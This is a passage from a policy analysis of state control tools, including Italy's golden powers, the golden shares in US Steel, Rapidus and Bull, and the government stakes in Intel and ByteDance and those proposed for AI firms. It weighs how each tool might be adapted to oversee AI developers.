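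A court suspended the fine within about a month, according to Digital TV Europe's *Telecom Italia escapes fine over Vivendi control* (2018). By then the activist fund Elliott had taken control of the board from Vivendi. The Council of State annulled the regulator's ruling in December 2020, according to Consob's website. Italy's supreme court let that judgment stand, Euronews (2023) reported. The government had fined Telecom Italia for not reporting Vivendi's control, so the annulment removed an important basis for the fine.

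The 2017 conditions were still in force in August 2025, seven years after Vivendi lost control of Telecom Italia's board. Ministers simplified them that month as part of their review of Telecom Italia's sale of its subsidiary Sparkle. Vivendi sold its last shares to the Italian postal company in December 2025 (Poste Italiane, 2025).

AI safety requirements would also need to survive changes of ownership, and a statute like Italy's makes that easier than a CFIUS agreement does. But the dispute over the fine shows the risk of relying on "control" as a trigger. Lawyers argued for years over whether a 24 percent shareholder controlled an ordinary listed company. Control would be even more open to dispute at OpenAI and Anthropic, where it does not follow the size of shareholdings.

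### The chip vetoes

Vetoes are rare. Fonte and Cao (2021) counted five between 2012 and November 2021, four of them against Chinese companies.

In December 2020 Shenzhen Invenland, a Chinese company, reported that it had acquired 70 percent of LPE, a small company near Milan, according to Caixin Global's *China Targeted Milan Semiconductor Firm Before Draghi’s Veto* (2021). Prime Minister Mario Draghi's government vetoed the deal on March 31, 2021. Draghi called semiconductors strategically important, according to Business Recorder's *Italy vetoes takeover of semiconductor firm by Chinese company Shenzhen*. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, says the government likely acted because LPE's epitaxy reactors, machines that grow thin crystal layers on silicon wafers, have military uses.

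In December 2025 ministers stopped XINGR, a Singaporean company, from buying 45 percent of Exsemicon, which makes advanced circuit boards. They considered conditions to protect Exsemicon's know-how but decided compliance would be too hard to monitor. American officials had reached a similar conclusion about Lattice. Governments seem to use vetoes partly because they can't check whether buyers keep promises to protect know-how, and AI developers have a lot of valuable know-how.

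### 5G purchasing plans

In 2019 Italy extended its golden powers to contracts for 5G equipment, the first time they had covered ordinary purchases as well as corporate transactions. Operators initially had to notify the government of each contract with a non-EU supplier. In October 2020 the government vetoed a contract for the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to supply the core of Fastweb's 5G network. The core directs traffic for the whole network, so an intruder there could do more damage than one at a single antenna. In May 2021 ministers let Vodafone use Huawei equipment in its radio network, on conditions that reportedly limited Huawei's ability to repair faults remotely.

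Since 2022, operators have instead filed a yearly plan listing the goods and services they intend to buy to design, build, maintain and run their 5G networks. They file an update if the plan changes. The duty applies to both Italian and foreign companies, according to Squire Patton Boggs. The government has 30 days to approve the plan, impose conditions or veto it, and can take up to 100 days in complex cases. An operator that ignores the rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its turnover.

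The government received 26 plans and updates in 2025. It approved 21, including 15 with conditions, and found that the law did not cover the other five. Eolo, an internet provider, received three approvals that year, for a new plan in July and for updates in April and December. Officials took extra time with Telecom Italia and Iliad to look for weaknesses in the networks.

In 13 of the 15 conditional approvals, ministers extended the conditions from the operator's earlier plans. The published summaries do not name suppliers or give the conditions, so outsiders can't tell whether officials keep extending them because they work well or because nobody has reconsidered them. The business association Assonime (2025) wants parliament to repeal the 5G article.

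### Results and monitoring in 2025

Companies sent the government 903 notifications in 2025, up from 660 in 2024 and eight in 2014. They also used a shorter procedure 178 times to ask in advance whether the law applied to them.

| Outcome in 2025 | Notifications |
|---|---|
| Outside the law | 443 |
| Cleared without conditions | 404 |
| Cleared with conditions | 29 |
| Vetoed | 2 |
| 5G plans approved without conditions | 6 |
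| 5G plans approved with conditions | 15 |
| Withdrawn or returned for refiling | 4 |

Besides Exsemicon, the government vetoed an American company's purchase of Tekne, which makes military vehicles and electronics, so Italy blocks buyers from allied countries too.

Almost half the notifications were unnecessary. *Mercato concorrenza regole e poteri speciali in un contesto geopolitico instabile* (2026) attributes this to the fear of fines, which leads companies to file even in doubtful cases and burdens both them and the officials who read the filings. An AI law with heavy penalties and vague definitions could have the same effect, and specialists who can judge whether a model is dangerous are too scarce to spend their time on irrelevant paperwork.

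A ministry or a special committee monitors each set of conditions. An interministerial committee does this for 5G plans, and another committee oversees Telecom Italia's sale of Sparkle. Outside 5G, about one in six conditions in 2025 required regular reports, often every six or twelve months. Others protected supplies, know-how or research.

The prime minister's annual report has chapters on cases, European cooperation and court rulings, but none on compliance. Parliament therefore has no regular account of how often companies break their conditions or what happens when they do. GAO's audits of American mitigation agreements were unflattering, but they gave Congress numbers.

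### AI and data centers

In 2025, AI accounted for 3.5 percent (about 16) of the notifications that the law covered, data processing for 7.7 percent, and cloud computing for 0.7 percent.

One case involved Leonardo, a supercomputer unrelated to the defense company of the same name. It belongs to a European network of research machines, and an Italian subsidiary of the French technology group Atos manages it. After another French company agreed to buy the subsidiary, the government imposed conditions in January 2026 to preserve Leonardo's research programs and keep Italy from depending on others for the technology. The health ministry led the review because medical researchers use the machine, and it now shares the monitoring with the environment ministry. Health officials are an odd choice to check the security of a computing cluster, though they can judge what medical research needs.

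Unlike CFIUS, Italy can also attach conditions to some greenfield investments. It did so when a Hong Kong company set up an Italian subsidiary for the Chinese carmaker Changan. Italian ministers might therefore be able to set security terms for a foreign company building a data center in Italy, if they consider the site strategic.

Separately from golden powers, the cabinet had declared seven data center projects to be of strategic national interest by August 2026, according to *L'Italia non ha ancora una strategia sui data center* (Bonato, 2026). Italy still had no national law on data centers. In November the government was considering a single set of rules that would include an assessment of whether a data center's use serves the public interest, according to *Rivoluzione data center* (il Giornale, 2026). Such an assessment could give officials a reason to ask who trains models there and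 under what safeguards.

Under the present law, though, an AI developer does not have to notify the government of a training run or a release, because the duty to notify depends on changes in who owns, controls or can use strategic assets. For civilian assets, ministers can veto a company's decision only if it creates an exceptional threat that other Italian and EU rules do not address, so the veto becomes harder to justify as Europe writes more rules for AI models.

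### A yearly plan for AI developers

The 5G system is the golden power closest to continuing oversight, because operators have to file every year even if nobody buys or sells a share. A similar law could require AI developers to submit a yearly plan listing the training runs they expect to start, the data centers they will use, the people who can copy the weights, and the tests and outside audits they intend to carry out.

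But 5G operators buy finished equipment from suppliers officials already know, whereas AI developers can't describe a model's dangerous abilities before training it. Developers would need to file an update with test results before each release, much as Eolo filed updates when its purchases changed. Officials could check security and audit arrangements once a year and spend the rest of their time on the updates. The law would also have to let officials reopen an approved plan if a model proved more dangerous during training than expected.

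Italy's coordination group could reasonably make the final decision, since it brings together the defense, health and industry ministries and the cybersecurity agency. It would be much less suited to judging test results. The group often asks outside companies for advice, and in the Exsemicon case it questioned the chip maker STMicroelectronics. But the companies that know most about frontier models are the developer's competitors, which would gain from a delay. A government would therefore need its own evaluators, or independent ones it trusted.

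Thirty days might be enough to repeat the most important tests on a new model if the evaluators had access from the first day. A hundred days would seriously delay a company that releases several models a year. Developers would press for exemptions for minor versions, and might then describe important changes as minor.

In Italy, an operator can treat its plan as approved if the government does not answer by the deadline. That is tolerable for routine network equipment, but if the same rule applied to AI models, an overworked office could let a dangerous one through by default. If the law instead required explicit approval, a slow office could hold up a harmless model for months. The government could reduce both problems by hiring enough evaluators and requiring written approval only for models above a set level of computing power or ability.

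Italy could impose such a plan only on activities within its reach, such as training in Italian data centers or sales to Italian customers. The leading developers are American, so the plan would have the most effect in the United States, where Congress would have to create the power to impose it. A Congress willing to do that could also pass ordinary safety rules for all developers and use yearly plans for details that are hard to write into a statute.

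## Golden shares since 2024: US Steel, Rapidus and Bull

Three governments have taken new golden shares since 2024, although Italy had replaced its own with a statute. France obtained one in the supercomputer maker Bull, the United States in US Steel, and Japan in the chip maker Rapidus. Unlike Portugal and New Zealand, which created their golden shares while selling state companies, these three governments had to bargain with companies they did not control.

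### Decisions that need consent at US Steel

Japan's Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy US Steel for about $14 billion. CFIUS warned that a global steelmaker might cut production in the United States, and President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025. President Trump, who had also promised to block it, ordered a new review instead. His order of June 13, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (Trump 2025), let the deal go ahead on condition that the companies sign a mitigation agreement. *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu 2025) reports that no president had previously reopened a CFIUS case that a predecessor had closed.

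The full agreement is confidential. Nippon Steel promised about $11 billion of investment by 2028, a board with a majority of American citizens, and a committee of three independent directors to supervise compliance (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). US Steel also issued the government one share of Class G preferred stock. Unlike the government's stake in Intel, this share has no financial value, since it pays no dividend and the government cannot transfer it. It lets the government appoint one director and veto decisions listed in US Steel's charter. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reprints the list as it stood in June 2025.

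| Decision that needs consent | Time limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Changing the charter | Changes that the mitigation agreement provides for |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal home abroad | None |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying promised investments | Depends on the company receiving permits quickly |
| Closing, idling or selling a plant | Until June 18, 2027 for Granite City Works and June 18, 2035 for other plants; temporary idling and events beyond the company's control are exempt |
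| Failing to follow officials' recommendations on trade actions | None |
| Buying an American business that competes with US Steel or its suppliers | Only material purchases |
| Selling steel on the spot market at an average price below 85 percent of a market index | Measured over six months |
| Accepting direct financial help from the Japanese government | Loans on commercial terms and aid for research in Japan are exempt |
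| Cutting employees' base salaries | Until June 18, 2030 |
| Making material changes to the sourcing of steel and raw materials in the United States | Changes meant to benefit the company or its customers are exempt |

US Steel's public summary of the share also mentions moving production or jobs abroad, which the charter does not list separately. Some items matter less than they seem to. For example, the price floor covers only spot sales, which made up 24 percent of 2024 sales in US Steel's flat-rolled business and 44 percent in its mini mills, according to S&P Global (2025).

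The charter makes any of these actions "null and void" if US Steel takes them without consent. The law firm Cravath's *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves Nippon Steel’s Proposed Acquisition* (2025) points out that this goes beyond CFIUS's usual penalties, because the government becomes an active shareholder that can decide important matters itself.

David Plotinsky, a former acting chief of the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, found the change less striking. He told S&P Global that the share's aims were "not that different from what CFIUS often does". But he knew of no earlier case in which CFIUS had required capital spending, and neither he nor the other lawyers quoted could name one in which it had taken a share.

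### President Trump as the named holder

The terms name Donald J. Trump, and while he is president, consent must come from him or someone he designates. At any other time, it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments, which monitor the mitigation agreement. The next president will therefore not inherit the personal veto, though both departments will answer to him or her. Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, thought the direct role for a president was unique but might make little practical difference, because the departments answer to the president anyway.

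The charter also bars some people from acting for Trump, including anyone affiliated with Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace US Steel's management earlier in 2025. US Steel seems to have worried that a business opponent might use the government's veto.

In a letter to US Steel's general counsel on November 20, 2025, Trump (2025) wrote that "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold" the share. He designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the consent rights, and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board. The companies had said an independent director would fill this seat. Shapiro is independent of Nippon Steel but works for the government. Unless Trump decides otherwise, both men keep these roles as long as they are government employees.

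The letter cites a newer version of the charter that places the consent rights in a different article, so some details of the June list may have changed.

### Granite City

In early September 2025, less than three months after the takeover closed, US Steel told the 800 workers at Granite City Works in Illinois that operations there would stop in November, though it planned to keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned the chief executive, David Burritt, and said that he would not allow the shutdown and that Trump would use the golden share, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Paoli's *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (2025). US Steel reversed its decision on September 19 and promised to keep supplying the plant with steel slabs "indefinitely", according to AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U.S. Steel Granite City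 Shutdown* (2025).

By this account, the government only had to threaten to use the share, although headlines reported that Trump had used it. The threat was credible because the charter named the plant and gave a date. US Steel could have argued that a stoppage on full pay was only "temporary idling", which the charter permits. But that would have meant fighting the government a few months after it had approved the takeover, and the company gave way within days.

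The golden share saved less than the headlines suggested, because Granite City was only processing slabs from elsewhere. It relied on them because one of the site's two blast furnaces had been idle since a strike in 2023. In December 2025, U. S. Steel (2025) announced that it would restart this furnace and attributed the decision to customer demand and ordinary planning. U. S. Steel (2026) reported that the plant was making steel again by March 30, 2026, and that the company had hired about 400 people.

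The charter forbade US Steel to close the plant but did not require it to light a furnace, so the company's explanation is plausible, even though it has an obvious reason not to credit the government. The veto may have helped indirectly by keeping the site running until demand improved. Under the June 2025 terms, US Steel can close Granite City without anyone's approval after June 18, 2027.

No second intervention of this kind appears to have become public. The share came up in the 2026 contract talks with the United Steelworkers, which had opposed the takeover. According to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), it does not stop US Steel from moving work to non-union plants inside the United States, one of the union's chief worries. Alvin Velazquez, a labor law professor at Indiana University, thought the share gave the union some leverage but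 called it "a wild card" because so much depended on the president.

In November the union and the company reached a tentative contract for more than 10,000 workers. It includes $4.5 billion of investment at union-represented sites, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). The union had to bargain for that investment because the charter protects the total investment and the plants but reserves none of the money for union workers.

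### Rapidus and votes that grow in a crisis

Japan obtained its golden share in exchange for funding Rapidus, a Tokyo company that is trying to mass-produce the most advanced chips. The government had already promised Rapidus more than ¥1.7 trillion when the industry ministry announced a new aid scheme in 2025. Companies that take this aid must give the state a golden share and some ordinary votes, according to The Japan Times. The Information-Technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the ministry, holds the golden share. The company drafts the share's terms, and the ministry then screens them.

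The ministry selected Rapidus in November 2025. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2025), the minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said the project "cannot afford to fail". In February 2026 the government announced that it had invested ¥100 billion and that 32 companies had put in another ¥167.6 billion, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds*.

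The state supplied 37 percent of that money and became the largest shareholder, but it has only 11.5 percent of the votes. Most of its stock therefore carries no votes for now. If the business deteriorates, the state's share of the votes can rise to 40 percent. Merging a Japanese company or changing its charter normally takes two thirds of the votes cast, so the state could then block either on its own. The golden share also lets it veto key management decisions at any time, though the government has not published a list of those decisions.

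Officials limited the state's votes to keep its influence on Rapidus small in normal times. This fits the rest of the scheme, which requires companies to raise as much private money as possible and guarantees only part of their debts so that they do not depend on the state. The government also plans to sell its Rapidus stock eventually. Private investors might have contributed less if they had expected civil servants to run the company, and the veto lets the state protect its money without running it.

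This restraint may not last. Jiji Press reports that the state's share of the votes will rise to 60 percent if the government invests a further ¥150 billion by March 2027, as it plans to. If that figure also applies in normal times, the state will have a majority and much less need for a golden share.

### Bull, from golden share to state ownership

Bull belonged to the French technology group Atos, whose Italian subsidiary managed the Leonardo supercomputer. Atos, Bull and the French state agreed on a golden share in June 2024, and Bull issued it on November 8, according to Atos' *Bull SA issues preferred share to the French State* (2024). Under the share, Bull needed the state's prior approval for certain decisions about what Atos called "sovereign sensitive activities". The state could also send a representative, at first without a vote, to Bull's governing bodies.

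The state also gained the right to buy the sensitive activities if an outsider's stake in either Atos or Bull reached 10 percent of the shares or votes, or any higher multiple of 10 percent, and the parties could not agree on how to protect national interests. Including Atos mattered because an investor could have gained influence over Bull by buying Atos shares, which trade on the Paris stock exchange. France's investment screening law continued to apply alongside the golden share.

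On July 31, 2025, less than nine months after Bull issued the golden share, Atos agreed to sell all of Bull to the state. The sale closed on March 31, 2026, for up to €404 million, of which €104 million depends on later conditions, according to Atos Group (2026). The business makes supercomputers and equipment for AI and quantum computing, and had revenue of about €700 million in 2025.

The share looks like a stopgap. The state relied on it for nearly 17 months, and may have wanted it mainly to keep the business as it was while negotiating a purchase from Atos. There is no sign that an outside investor triggered the state's right to buy. Atos was selling because it wanted to concentrate on cybersecurity and digital services. A veto could have blocked an unwelcome buyer, but it could not make Atos want to keep Bull or invest in it.

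A government with a golden share in a failing AI developer would have the same problem. It could forbid the company to sell its model weights abroad, but someone would still have to pay for the servers and the security staff. France could afford to buy Bull, but few governments could rely on buying a company the size of OpenAI as a fallback.

### How the three shares compare

| | US Steel | Rapidus | Bull |
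|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision on the charter's list | A key management decision; deterioration of the business adds ordinary votes | A decision about sensitive activities, or an outsider reaching 10 percent of Bull or Atos |
| Scope | Plants, investment, prices, pay, sourcing and trade | Key management decisions | Sensitive activities only |
| Holder | President Trump, then two federal departments | An agency under the industry ministry | The French state |
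| Duration | No end date for the share, but several protections expire between 2027 and 2035 | No announced end date, though the state plans to sell its other stock | Nearly 17 months before the state bought the company |
| Court review | No known case | No known case | No known case, but EU limits on golden shares apply |

The June 2025 list of US Steel decisions that need Trump's consent is much more precise than Portugal's broad rights over Portugal Telecom. But it doesn't limit his reasons for refusing or set a deadline for his answer. A veto like this would probably fail the European Court of Justice's tests. A US court could perhaps decide whether a particular decision is on the list, but only if US Steel were willing to sue a government whose goodwill it needs.

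None of the published terms contains an AI safety duty. Of the three companies, Bull is the closest to AI development because it builds machines on which others can train AI models. But France wanted to protect national control of the technology, and the announced terms set no conditions on how customers use it. The full agreements might contain more, though US Steel's is unlikely to include a duty to test AI models.

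### Terms that an AI developer's charter could borrow

US Steel's charter requires the company to get the government's consent before it disregards officials' advice on trade actions or delays an investment it has promised. Because the company needs consent not to act, the government's veto works much like the duties New Zealand placed on Telecom. An AI developer's charter could similarly require the government's consent before the company skips a test ahead of a model's release or cuts its spending on security.

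Making breaches "null and void" would help less at an AI company than at US Steel. If US Steel sold a plant without consent, a court could treat the sale as void and require the buyer to return the plant, but a court cannot undo a skipped test or the publication of a model's weights. The government would need to learn of the decision beforehand, so the charter would have to require notice as well as consent. US Steel announced its plans for Granite City to 800 workers two months in advance, whereas an AI developer might tell very few people that it was about to drop a safety test.

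The Rapidus arrangement suggests a way to give the state more influence only when something goes wrong. A developer could issue stock whose votes increase after a theft of model weights or a failure to report a serious incident. Investors might accept that more readily than a permanent veto. But the parties would have to agree on who decides whether such an event has happened, and the state would gain the extra votes only after the damage was done. At Anthropic, the extra votes would also achieve little unless the founders gave up their majority.

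The hardest step is still getting any such share into a developer's charter. Cooley and colleagues note that nothing currently stops CFIUS from requiring a golden share in a future deal without involving the president, and they fear that CFIUS could "effectively nationalize" almost any American business with a link to national or economic security. That fear is overstated, because CFIUS would still need a foreign purchase that it has the power to review.

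## Government stockholdings, from Intel and ByteDance to proposals for AI developers

When a government buys ordinary stock, the size of its stake is a poor guide to its control. The United States owns about 10 percent of Intel but has no seat on its board. The Chinese state owns 1 percent of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China but has a director there with a say over content. In 2026, American politicians and companies proposed government stakes in AI developers of 5 to 50 percent, and these proposals also differ more in the rights they include than in their size.

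### Intel's 10 percent

The government paid for its Intel stake with subsidies. It had promised Intel grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 for building factories in the United States, and had awarded it money under Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to pay $5.7 billion of the grants early and to go ahead with $3.2 billion of Secure Enclave payments. In return, Intel issued 274.6 million shares to the department and put another 158.7 million in escrow, which the department receives as it makes the Secure Enclave payments.

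Intel described the stake as passive when it announced the deal, with no board seat and no right to inside information. The government also gave up most of its freedom to vote. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 22, the Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and recommended proposals, and against all other proposals. It may vote as it likes only on matters that would break the agreement, hinder Intel in carrying it out, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.

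The government's commitment to vote with Intel's board makes the board more secure. If other shareholders proposed an outside safety audit and the board opposed it, the government would normally have to vote no. Intel warned investors that the arrangement would reduce the influence of their votes.

One term does put pressure on a business decision, whether Intel keeps control of the foundry business that runs its chip factories. The government holds a five-year warrant to buy up to 240.5 million new Intel shares at $20 each, but can use it only if Intel's ownership of the foundry business falls below 51 percent. At a market price of $50, that right would be worth about $7.2 billion, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. It would be worth nothing if the stock were below $20, which is most likely when Intel is in trouble and tempted to sell its factories.

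An AI developer could issue a similar warrant that the government could exercise if the developer released a model without testing it. This would penalize the developer's owners without giving officials a veto or a board seat, though someone would have to decide whether the tests had been good enough.

The government can require less of Intel as a shareholder than it could as a source of grants. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27, the Commerce Department no longer requires Intel to reach project milestones before it receives money, share unusually high cash flow from its projects, or follow workforce policies beyond what the law requires. The department kept limits on expansion in certain foreign countries, on joint research with certain foreign entities, and on using the grants for dividends or share buybacks. Intel may have to repay some or all of the money if it breaks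 these rules. The original grant agreement resembled a set of safety requirements more than the stock does, because it listed things Intel had to do and let the government withhold payment.

The deal's legal basis is also uncertain. The CHIPS Act authorizes subsidies for chip makers but does not expressly provide for taking stock in return. Intel told investors that a court, Congress or the executive branch could later find all or part of the deal unauthorized or void. The leading AI developers have no comparable grants to convert into stock, so a government stake in one would need a different legal basis.

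### China's 1 percent

The Chinese government takes much smaller stakes but gets more control from them. A special management share is usually about 1 percent of the subsidiary that holds a company's Chinese licenses, and it comes with a board seat. China's 2017 rules on internet news services provide for such shares.

In April 2021 a state-owned company bought 1 percent of Beijing ByteDance Technology, a ByteDance subsidiary that held licenses for the news app Toutiao and for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. A fund that China's internet regulator had helped set up owned part of the buyer. The buyer put a government official, Wu Shugang, on the subsidiary's three-member board. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the subsidiary's charter gave Wu a say in strategy, mergers, the use of profits and the pay of top executives. He could also appoint the chief editor, who oversees content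 on the company's Chinese platforms.

TikTok says that Chinese law requires the share for news licenses and that the share gives the state no power over ByteDance's business abroad. The charter gives the state no such power, but many of ByteDance's staff work in China and have to obey Chinese law regardless of the charter.

It is hard to show that the share changed much. In April 2018, three years before the purchase, regulators shut down ByteDance's popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized publicly and promised to increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. So the state could already make ByteDance obey by threatening to close its apps. A director may hear of plans earlier and object before they become public, but outsiders seldom see such objections, and no veto by Wu appears to have become public.

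A government director at an AI developer could similarly see test results before a release. In the United States, though, the director could not back up an objection by threatening to revoke a license.

China also makes more conventional investments in AI. Its national AI fund began in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) from a state semiconductor fund, according to The Wire China. The fund is meant to make China self-sufficient in AI, so the government has more reason to use it to speed developers up than to restrain them.

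### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the American public to own half of the AI industry and hold half of the votes. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, would impose a tax that companies pay in newly issued stock. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more and give them to the Treasury, halving every existing owner's percentage. The company would have to do this for each class of stock and match any shares it issued later. A company that handed over too few shares could owe 60 percent.

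The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, AI hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. This computing threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. Companies would have 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses. Read literally, the bill would stop Amazon from keeping its stake in Anthropic while running an online store. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, argues the plan would slow innovation.

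A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage and vote the stock. The president would choose the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker. No more than four could belong to one party, but when one party controls both chambers, its leaders would draw up every list. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a kind of protection the Supreme Court has narrowed since 2020.

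The commission would also put as many directors on each company's board as its votes allowed. These directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put these goals ahead of profit without breaching their legal duties to the company, which would remove an obstacle that other government-appointed directors face.

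This would give the commission real influence over safety, although the bill does not require companies to test models, report incidents, admit auditors or stop a release. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution but could not pass one alone. Its directors could block a release only if the decision came to the board, and managers may not need the board's approval. To make that approval mandatory, the commission's directors would have to persuade some of their colleagues, perhaps by holding up the budget until they agreed.

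The bill would also create a conflict at Anthropic, where one special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes. Anthropic would apparently have to issue an identical share to the government, but two shares cannot each carry 50.1 percent, so Congress or a court would have to decide who controlled the company.

Another provision could get in the way of safety by barring the commission from using its votes at competing companies in any way that had the effect of coordinating their competitive conduct. If the commission made every developer hold back a risky type of model until better tests existed, a developer could argue that it had broken this rule. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* quotes the senator as wanting Americans to be able to slow AI down. But if the commission could slow only one company at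 a time, that company's rivals would gain the most.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. The bill will expire if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, though Sanders could reintroduce it.

### OpenAI's 5 percent

OpenAI has discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake and proposed that other American developers give similar ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI sees the stake as a way to share AI's gains with the public. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the shares might go into Trump accounts (a federal savings scheme for children) or a similar scheme for American households. OpenAI's chief executive,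 Sam Altman, also met privately with Senator Sanders just after the senator announced his own plan, Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported.

The other companies seem less interested. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware, and eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reported that Microsoft and Meta showed little interest in government stakes. A deal would probably also need an act of Congress, TechSpot reported. No agreement appears to have followed.

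President Trump supports the general idea. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters on June 5, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He has talked of giving "pieces" of the companies to the American public, and Vice President JD Vance said the president preferred equity to cash payouts. These remarks were about money, and Trump does not appear to have published a plan with voting rights or safety duties.

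A 5 percent stake in ordinary stock would leave control with OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's founders. The government had just shown that it could delay models without owning any stock. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to postpone the wide release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so. It also ordered Anthropic to keep its most advanced models away from foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended access to the models, and the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, BNN Bloomberg reported.

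| Holding | Share of equity | Board seats | Votes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government in Intel | About 10% | None | Must follow the board, with three exceptions | Closed in August 2025 |
| Chinese state in ByteDance's subsidiary | 1% | One of three | Rights set out in the charter | Bought in April 2021 |
| Sanders bill | 50% of each class | As many as the votes allow | Free, but may not coordinate competitors | Not passed |
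| OpenAI's offer | 5% | None announced | None announced | No known agreement |

### Shared gains and a public voice

In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Wu (2026) asks which ownership mechanisms redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. The two goals require different shareholder rights, since nonvoting stock is enough to pay the public a dividend, while a golden share can provide a veto without any claim on profits. The Sanders bill uses the same shares for both redistribution and oversight.

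Sanders argues that the public deserves a share because companies built AI from the writing, art, code and research of millions of people. He makes a separate case for control, telling reporters that he wanted to go further than Altman and give the public "the ability to stand up and say no", according to Roll Call. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other. For example, the government could share the gains through a tax and leave safety to a regulator.

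But a commission with half the votes could press a developer to delay a model even if no statute covered the danger. As an owner, it would also get information that officials might otherwise have to request or subpoena.

Much would depend on who held the stock and what they were required to do with it. Omarova (2026) compares sovereign wealth funds, national development banks and state holding companies, using examples from Norway, Germany and Singapore, and argues that institutional design is central to the success of industrial strategy. The Sanders bill specifies who would vote the shares and requires the commission to publish its votes quarterly. The reports of OpenAI's offer don't specify who would hold the stock or what the holder would have to do with it.

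### When the regulator owns stock

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it enforces a rule that costs the company money. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, expect such a government to remove regulations, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI even where it is a bad idea. The first author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator. Both authors share the senator's goals and do not oppose public stakes outright, but they think companies would gain more influence over the government than the government would gain over companies.

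That influence could be strong under the senator's plan. His office values the fund at $7 trillion and expects it to pay every American about $1,000 a year. If a safety rule cut share prices by 10 percent, the fund would lose $700 billion and each person's annual payment would eventually fall by about $100.

The payments would also require cash, which the senator says would come from dividends because the fund could not sell its stock. A 5 percent payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. Since the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total, and many of them are not yet profitable. Commissioners who delayed a valuable model might have to explain to voters why their payments had shrunk.

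To prevent personal conflicts of interest, the bill would bar commissioners from owning stock in the companies and from working for any of them for five years after leaving. But these rules would not remove the fund's own interest in higher profits.

Sanders and Schneier cite Norway as a warning. They argue that its sovereign wealth fund's stakes in oil companies have not made those companies greener, and that dependence on oil has held back the government's climate policy. But the fund invests only outside Norway and usually holds small stakes, so it has little power to steer the companies. Norway's dependence on oil comes more from its 78 percent tax on oil profits and its direct majority stake in Equinor, the national oil company, than from the fund's stakes.

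The Norwegian tax raises a problem for the paper's alternative, a tax on the energy that data centers use. A government that relied on such a tax would also lose money if AI slowed down. But its conflict of interest would probably be weaker than if it owned stock, because share prices depend on profits expected many years ahead and can fall the day a regulator announces a delay.

Their other proposal is an "AI public option", a model that public institutions build and run to compete with private ones. They point to Apertus, a Swiss model built by universities and public servants, though they admit it does not seriously compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. A public option might push companies toward more openness, but it would not let anyone stop a private developer's training run.

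Several writers suspect that companies offer stock to get easier treatment. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mention government contracts and friendship with Trump as possible motives. These are guesses, but a stake would give officials a reason to protect the company even if Altman's motives were generous.

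A government owner might also try to influence what AI models tell people. R Street, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, asks whether outputs and content policies would change to suit the executive branch. The best evidence for this worry is ByteDance, which R Street does not mention. The state's director there reportedly has power over the choice of chief editor. Neither 5 percent of OpenAI's stock nor shares like the government's in Intel would provide such a power. The Sanders commission might be able to acquire one, since its goals are broad and the bill does not put model outputs off limits.

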